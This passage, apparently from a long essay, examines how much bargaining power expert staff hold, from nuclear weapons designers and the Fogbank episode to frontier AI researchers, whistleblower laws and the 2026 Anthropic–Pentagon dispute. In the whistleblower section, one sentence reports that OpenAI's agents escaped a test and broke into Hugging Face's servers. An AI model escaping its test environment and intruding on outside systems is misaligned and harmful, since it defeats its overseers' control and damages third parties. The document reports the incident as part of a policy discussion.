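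The interviewees thought a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another counted about seventy. Suppose there are 70 designers, each of whom trains for ten years and then works for another twenty. Three or four will retire each year, so the laboratories will need about 35 trainees to replace them. A colleague or an advanced trainee can soon take over from one designer who quits, but if all 70 quit together, the trainees lose their teachers and the government may have to wait most of a decade for a full replacement. The designers could have had great leverage as a group even though each had very little.

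MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how the bomb had spread. The wartime physicists had expected the design work to be easy. In a newspaper version of the argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recall that Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with about 3,000 technical staff. Later programmes had help but still struggled:

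| Programme | Help from an earlier programme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American bomb from Fuchs | Took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | Took five years and could not make an exact copy |
| Pakistan | A tested Chinese design, according to American officials | Took several years to master part of it |
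| Iraq | Foreign equipment and published research | Had no finished design by 1991 and lacked skilled staff |

The evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge in weapons design is weaker than it looks. As MacKenzie concedes, most of these countries had to produce their own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so the total time they took doesn't show how long design alone would have taken. The first tests by new nuclear countries also all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the essential skills were almost impossible to learn from a distance. Dennis treats Livermore's early failures as an excellent example of missing tacit knowledge, because its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. But they had deliberately departed from the Los Alamos designs, so they might have failed even with more experience.

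The designers also had a reason to stress their own judgement, because many of them opposed a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban also believed in tacit knowledge, as did computer specialists who might have preferred to credit their codes. This makes the testimony more convincing, but most of it came from people who worked on sophisticated modern weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

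Their argument is therefore compatible with the Nth Country Experiment. Three good physicists could produce a plausible basic design, but a government that wanted a reliable modern arsenal needed a large organisation with practical experience. Dennis sensibly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but probably doesn't stop it. The delay can still be enough to give a scientist bargaining power.

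Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, later revised the uninvention argument with a "transactional" view of tacit knowledge. On this view, tacit knowledge depends more on dealings between the people who need it and the people who have it than on a fixed stock that shrinks as designers retire. A laboratory that can no longer test might lose some old skills but develop others, such as comparing simulations with archived data. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted a magazine issue to how it preserves, protects and teaches knowledge, including an archive of past research and new ways of training weapons staff.

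Sims's view explains how the laboratories could keep working without the old designers, but it can't show whether the new experts' judgements are right. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961, people began to believe their codes completely. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated the effect of ageing on many of the weapons.

### Fogbank

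The United States accidentally tested the uninvention argument on a small scale with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government decided in the early 1990s to end production and then dismantled the plant. It needed more Fogbank when it began refurbishing the W76 to extend the warhead's life.

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, needed Fogbank to refurbish warheads, it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make it. The report also found that the agency had kept few records of the 1980s process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. The first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008, and the agency spent $69 million on the production problems.

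NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had to rebuild a production line from nothing and that retirements had made this harder. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supports arms reductions, argued that the auditors had found bad management, not missing expertise. The Center was partly right. The agency recognised the risk early and planned to practise in a pilot plant, but didn't use the plant as intended. It also opened the new factory about a year late and was slow to develop a substitute. But the agency would not have needed such careful plans if it had kept a few experienced people or better records, so poor management does not rule out lost knowledge.

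In *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), Los Alamos explained that modern workers had purified an ingredient more thoroughly than their predecessors, which removed an impurity the material needed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so no one could have learned about it from retired staff or the old manuals. The knowledge was neither codified nor tacit, because the original process had worked partly by luck.

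Fogbank is evidence that a weapons complex can lose a capability in less than twenty years. Recovering it took only a few years and a tiny part of the weapons budget, but the rest of the complex was still working and old samples were available for comparison. A country that had dismantled everything would have had a much harder time. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people.

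### The killing of Iranian scientists

Attacks on Iran's nuclear scientists were a far more violent test of whether such experts could be replaced. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four scientists with reported links to the nuclear programme and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. Iran blamed Israel. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli officials regarded as the leader of Iran's earlier weapons research. In June 2025, Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, while also bombing nuclear sites.

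The early killings did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. Iran had installed about 8,600 centrifuges by early 2010 and roughly 19,000 by the second half of 2013. After Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment, and in April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before.

One reason may be that Iran had trained plenty of other people. Carrigan (2007) found in *Learning to build the bomb* that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own scientists, often after sending the first generation abroad to study. Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers by 2003. Iran's engineers could also solve practical problems themselves. When their centrifuges kept breaking, they eventually discovered that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands and that a drop of sweat could unbalance a machine.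 Once they had learned to use gloves, they could teach that to a new technician in a minute.

Iran's progress in enrichment is a poor measure of what the killings of its nuclear scientists did, because several of the dead were physicists or weapons researchers who did not run the centrifuge plants. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran halted its organised weapons programme in 2003, so outsiders had no known bomb project whose delay they could measure. Fear may have discouraged some recruits or made managers waste time on security, while anger may have brought in others. For 2025, the bombing makes it impossible to separate the effect of losing people from that of losing equipment. We can reasonably conclude that killing a few scientists did not cripple the enrichment programme, but the evidence does not show that Iran could replace its weapons specialists quickly.

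### The laboratories and the test ban

The laboratories' official role gave most American weapons scientists more influence than they could have had alone. The 1963 treaty had left underground testing legal, and a 1974 agreement limited only the size of those tests. When President Jimmy Carter tried to negotiate a complete ban, he needed to know whether the country could trust its weapons without testing them. The laboratory directors were officially responsible for answering that question, although their own laboratories would lose their tests under a ban.

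In the summer of 1978 Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore met President Carter and argued that the laboratories needed nuclear tests to keep the stockpile reliable. Carter had already retreated from an indefinite test ban to one lasting five years, and by September he was proposing three. Agnew later claimed that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind.

Carter could get advice from other experts. In August, Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, wrote to him with Richard Garwin and Carson Mark, the former head of its theoretical division, to say that the laboratories could keep existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests. The three knew as much about the subject as the current directors, but they would not have to vouch for the weapons under a ban. A treaty also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and sceptical senators would probably ask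 the current directors for their opinion.

Agnew probably exaggerated his part. The Joint Chiefs and Energy Secretary James Schlesinger also opposed a complete ban, and negotiators still disagreed about monitoring. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the treaty's remaining chances. Agnew left Los Alamos in 1979, but his successor had the same right to tell a president that the weapons might not work.

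In 1987, a Los Alamos expert quoted by McNamara said that deterrence required leaders to believe their weapons would work, and that this belief "rests solely on assurances given to those leaders by scientists". A president with thousands of finished warheads could easily wait out a labor strike by the designers, but still depended on scientists for those assurances.

The laboratories could not prevent the end of testing in 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed, so the government was no longer in a hurry for new designs. That June it cancelled its orders for new nuclear weapons, and in September Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on tests and told the president to pursue a full ban. President George H. W. Bush signed the measure under election-year pressure.

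The old weapons still needed checking. In its defence act for 1994, Congress required a programme to maintain the stockpile without nuclear tests, and the Energy Department formally adopted science-based stockpile stewardship in 1995. Laboratory staff would use computer simulations, smaller experiments, inspections of old weapons and records of past tests to certify every year that the weapons were safe and would work.

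Stewardship became part of the domestic bargain over the test ban. In August 1995 President Bill Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning even very small nuclear explosions. He promised to fund stewardship, keep the laboratories attractive to good scientists and preserve the ability to resume testing. He said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if his defence and energy secretaries, advised by the laboratory directors and others, could no longer certify a weapon essential to deterrence. The directors could start the process that might end the ban, although they had no formal veto.

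Critics of the laboratories called the programme a payoff. It did protect the laboratories' budgets and give them powerful new computers, and Clinton had good reason to want their support. But it also dealt with a real problem, as the Fogbank episode later confirmed. Any government that wanted to keep its weapons without testing them would have had to pay for much of the same work, so the funding alone doesn't show how much of it the laboratories won through leverage.

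Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. When the Senate considered it in October 1999, the laboratory directors testified that stewardship was making progress but that they could not guarantee its long-term success. This gave opponents a credible technical argument. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, though partisan hostility and doubts about detecting secret tests were also major reasons for the defeat.

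The laboratories' leverage depended on their willingness to refuse certification, and some weapons scientists doubted that willingness. When Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired staff in 1993, one predicted that plenty of people would be ready to certify untested weapons, especially if the designs were their own or if it would please someone in Washington. MacKenzie reports another suggestion, that the country consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons if it could not test them, and nobody in the published discussion objected.

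Doubts about old weapons did not get the laboratories everything they wanted. In the 2000s, supporters of a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, argued that it would be easier to maintain than ageing weapons. They cited the loss of Fogbank as part of their case, according to *Curating the Stockpile* by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Congress refused to fund the new warhead's development, and the Obama administration dropped it in 2009. By then Fogbank was back in production, and the laboratories went on refurbishing the old warheads.

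## AI researchers as private employees, 2014 to 2026

The federal government controlled Los Alamos, but the University of California ran the laboratory under contract from 1943 to 2006 and employed most of the people who worked there. The government had leverage over them because it funded the laboratory and could withdraw their clearances. It doesn't employ the researchers at frontier AI companies either, but several companies compete for them and most of their work needs no clearance.

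| | Weapons designer | Frontier AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Two design laboratories, both dependent on the same government | Several rival companies, or a new one |
| Pay | Mostly salary | Salary and shares, which can be worth millions |
| Secrecy | Criminal law, with long sentences for disclosing restricted data | Mostly contracts and trade-secret law |
| Legal protection | Reviews and hearings over clearances, under rules the government could change | Little protection from dismissal in the United States, and a few new whistleblower laws |
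| Ownership of the work | The government owns the weapons and their explosive material | The company owns the models and code |
| Who can punish dissent | The government can shut a designer out of the whole field | The employer can dismiss a researcher, but a rival can hire the same person |

AI researchers are much freer to leave than nuclear scientists were. Many American frontier companies are in California, where courts refuse to enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. But a researcher who leaves can't take the model, so the employer suffers only as far as the work depended on that person's skill. Researchers who own a few million dollars' worth of a company's shares also have a reason to stay and not to criticise the company in public.

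Rabi and Killian could advise Eisenhower directly, but AI researchers usually reach the state through their company, which may share their aims, adopt them under pressure or ignore them. Google gave way to its staff over Project Maven in 2018, but in 2026 it signed a new Pentagon deal after more than 600 employees had asked it to refuse classified work, according to Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Staff who want to change government policy therefore often need leverage over their employer, which in turn needs leverage over a government that may be able to buy from someone else.

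### DeepMind's terms of sale

DeepMind's founders tried to limit how their technology would be used when they sold the London company to Google in 2014. They turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, after Mark Zuckerberg refused to guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee the technology. Google agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company built, roughly a system that could match people at most intellectual work.

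The ethics board met once, in 2015. Its members included Larry Page, one of Google's founders, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to human survival. Lovely recounts that DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017. Google raised pay for them and their staff, and they stayed.

DeepMind and Google negotiated over a looser relationship until Google ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's managers had suggested a partial spin-off and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so it had reason to object to funding a company it no longer controlled. Instead, a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

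Google had also taken over DeepMind's health unit, which made an app for British hospitals. DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent company, and MIT Technology Review wrote that DeepMind seemed to be weakening that commitment.

The promise about military use lasted longer. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, and another executive announced a new Google AI policy that no longer ruled out applications "likely to cause harm". Hassabis denied that the change was a compromise to let him keep pursuing AGI, and said that democratic values were under threat and companies needed to work with governments.

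DeepMind's founders had the most leverage while they could still sell to Facebook instead of Google. After the sale, Google owned the technology and funded the work. The founders could have resigned, but they would have had to start again without DeepMind's research, and Google had made it more rewarding to stay. Lovely calls unbacked promises marketing. That seems about right for the ethics board, though the founders presumably took the terms seriously, since they accepted much less money to get them. In 2026, DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, and their demands again included an independent ethics body.

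### The OpenAI revolt

OpenAI's employees got much quicker results in November 2023 by threatening to leave together. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and neither investors nor staff could vote its directors out. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. It also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had supported Altman's dismissal.

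Altman negotiated over the weekend to return, but the talks failed. The board gave his job to Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. On Monday morning its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would form a new AI research team at Microsoft (Tech Monitor, 2023).

About 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees quickly signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Al Jazeera's *Openai Staff Threaten To Quit After Firing Of Ceo Sam Altman* (2023) quoted the letter as saying that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 people, or 97% of the staff, had signed by the end of Monday. One of them was Sutskever, who said he regretted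 his part in the dismissal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but even the first 500 would have been a clear majority.

The directors held out through Monday. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, although the staff had demanded that all four go. Altman also had to accept an investigation by a law firm. He regained his board seat only in March 2024, after the firm concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

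The employees had a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI paid them partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Investors had been preparing to buy some of these units at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

The threat was strong partly because all but 23 people at OpenAI had signed, whereas half of the hypothetical team of bomb designers stayed at work. Microsoft's offer also removed most of the usual risk of walking out. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and already had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could expect to continue the same work there.

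The board might still have refused, because its duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not to the company's profits. According to the employees, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. An ordinary strike would have put little pressure on a board that believed this. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same systems for a company with no such mission, and the directors would have lost OpenAI without slowing the technology down.

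Investors, like the staff, were still trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The investors could not dismiss the directors, so they benefited from the staff's threat, and the staff needed Microsoft's offer to make that threat believable. Altman got his job back, and investors and employees protected the value of their holdings. Many employees may also have been loyal to Altman or angry with a board that would not explain itself. Nobody can separate these motives from the financial one, since each gave employees a reason to want Altman back.

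The revolt is good evidence that AI staff can be indispensable as a group, but weaker evidence that they could force their company to give up something profitable. The signers wanted to restore their management, and Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that several executives signed at the outset. Organising against management is much harder. Microsoft would also have had little reason to promise 770 jobs to people demanding that OpenAI build AI more slowly.

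### Non-disparagement terms and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise.

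This let OpenAI buy silence at little cost, because it was offering people equity they already owned. It also worked on former employees, who no longer had a job to lose. Kokotajlo could expect little help from the law, but besides embarrassment, the company had a practical reason to give way. It paid its researchers partly in equity, which they would value less if they thought the company could take it back.

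In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

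"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published in June 2024, asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them to protect people who went public after other channels had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

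### Whistleblower laws

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), so officials may have to rely on insiders to hear about it. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but a company that sees something alarming in a test may have no duty to tell anyone.

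In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee if one had seen the danger and warned the government beforehand. A civil servant would have been safer, because federal law lets government employees report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law.

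California tried to close part of this gap with SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and share the reports with directors every quarter.

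Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies some serious weaknesses:

- Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A court could read this to include much of a company or only a few safety researchers.
- Contractors have no protection, though companies often use them to test models for dangerous abilities.
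- The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A researcher who expected 49 deaths might not qualify.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, that is about ten minutes' income, although the employee can also sue.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who was eligible for protection. The law also does little for someone who wants to warn the public, because its protection for reports of catastrophic risk does not cover talking to journalists.

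Connecticut and Illinois have since followed California's model, as Wilson Sonsini notes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois's monthly updates and quarterly summaries go beyond California's law, but California already required both. The Illinois governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

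| Law or bill | Status in 2026 | Protection for AI whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January | Reports of catastrophic risks or violations of the act |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Ban on retaliation in force since October, with anonymous channels due by January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with access to a state hotline |
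| New York RAISE Act | Amended version in force from January 2027 | None in the act, though the state's general law protects reports of serious public dangers |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still in committee in June | Reports of dangers to public safety or national security, even if legal |

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Under the bill, an employee could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if the employer retaliated, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed it. In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment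 to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three broader bills on frontier AI. None would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to speak, but the company loses nothing by ignoring a warning unless someone else acts on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law.

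### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two days earlier, its president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

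The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he heard the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, though talking to METR was part of his job. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive email and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

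Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and naturally sympathises with them, but OpenAI did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge its side. A private employer does not have to hold a hearing like Oppenheimer's, which, however unfair, produced a transcript and a dissenting opinion that anyone can now read.

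California's new law might give the three researchers little help, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. OpenAI could also manage without three people far more easily than without 747. The company could not shut them out of the field, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done to Oppenheimer, because its competitors were free to hire them. But they lost access to OpenAI's models and internal records, which outside evaluators cannot easily get from anyone else.

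## Staff opposition to military AI contracts, 2018 to 2026

The dismissals at OpenAI involved three people, while disputes over military AI have involved thousands of employees at several companies. Staff have persuaded an employer to give up a contract, but this has not stopped the military from getting similar technology elsewhere, because the Pentagon can usually buy from whichever company objects least.

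The 2018 boycott of KAIST, organised by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, was nominally the quickest success. Signers pledged not to visit the South Korean university, host its staff or work with them until its president promised that its new defence research centre would not develop weapons without meaningful human control. He gave that assurance within days, and Walsh called off the boycott. The threat was serious because KAIST needed foreign colleagues for its reputation. But KAIST did not have to close the centre, and the boycott did not restrict what its partner, the arms company Hanwha Systems, did elsewhere.

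### Project Maven and its aftermath

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Early in 2018, Google's staff found out about the company's part in it. About 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. That October it cited those principles when it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

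Google's employees got the concession they had asked for and a general rule as well. Maven brought in a tiny part of Google's revenue, while losing researchers to rivals would have been expensive. But Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the armed forces, took over much of the work, and in 2024 the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for a system that grew out of Maven. The Navy had similarly kept its missile guidance after MIT gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory.

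By 2024 Google tolerated protest far less than it had in 2018. That April, employees occupied offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people within days and about 50 in all, and kept the contract. There were far fewer protesters than in 2018, and Google could say it was punishing disruption rather than opinions. In May about 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, and some later complained they had received no meaningful response.

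In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Staff had won the pledge in 2018 but had no say in whether Google kept it.

### Anthropic's two limits

The main dispute of 2026 began when Anthropic itself, rather than its staff, refused part of a Pentagon request. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, and that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". According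 to the order, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allowed surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. But Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance were only contract terms. The company could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor shut the model down.

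On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger and label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without the limits.

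Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

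Trump's order gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, which is an unusually direct estimate of how long replacing it would take. Anthropic was hard enough to replace that the Pentagon wanted it to keep working during that period, but this was not enough to make the Pentagon accept its terms. The government also seemed to care more about the precedent than about the two uses. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but would not let a supplier hold what he called a veto.

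After Anthropic kept its limits, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts, and the company told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars as customers left, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's limits did not apply to the companies that replaced it.

Anthropic recovered some leverage in April when it announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity that the government badly wanted. Amodei was soon discussing it with senior White House officials. News reports that month said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. But the government could use Mythos without accepting the company's position on weapons or surveillance, and it did not withdraw the designation.

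### Staff at the other companies

Hegseth's threat depended on having other suppliers, so employees at Google and OpenAI tried to deny him those suppliers. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures while the letter was still open for signing, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signers withheld their names.

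In Emerson's terms, the signers wanted the weaker parties to form a coalition. If every frontier company had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept those limits or do without the best models. But Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed that week to supply the Pentagon for classified work. The signers also did not threaten to leave, unlike the OpenAI staff who got Altman reinstated in 2023.

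Altman told OpenAI's employees on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, which the press later obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he was a competitor who had just lost the business. But the agreement gave the Pentagon another supplier on the day it needed one, which the letter had been meant to prevent.

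On 13 March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and they filed again in April. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and Catholic theologians also filed briefs supporting Anthropic, so nobody can tell how much the employees influenced the case. The employees' support probably mattered more as a public act, because they were helping a rival of their own employers.

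Google signed its classified contract in April over its employees' objections. A spokeswoman said Google still supported the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That public statement is weaker than the contract terms Anthropic had insisted on. At the start of May the Pentagon announced its agreements with other companies, and a few days later DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise their unions, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

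The designation also made it harder for employees to win, even though they were as hard to replace as before. If, for example, a military contract is worth 10 units to a company and keeping it would cost 30 in resignations and bad publicity, the company should drop it, much as Google dropped Maven. But if dropping it also carries a one-in-four chance of a designation that would cost 100, dropping it costs 35 on average (the lost 10 plus an expected 25), so the company should keep the contract and put up with the protests.

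### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled for the company in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during a conflict.

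The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. The D.C. Circuit decided the second by two votes to one (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law that protects national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
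| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
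| Result | Designation and wider business ban unlawful | Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain lawful |

The different definitions explain much of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the definitions don't explain why the two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin relied partly on officials' behavior, which didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. They had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation and later sought access to Mythos. The D.C. Circuit's majority found a simpler motive in the failed negotiation.

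The courts also looked at different kinds of control. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has it. The appeals court replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court also noted several occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had dealt with one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

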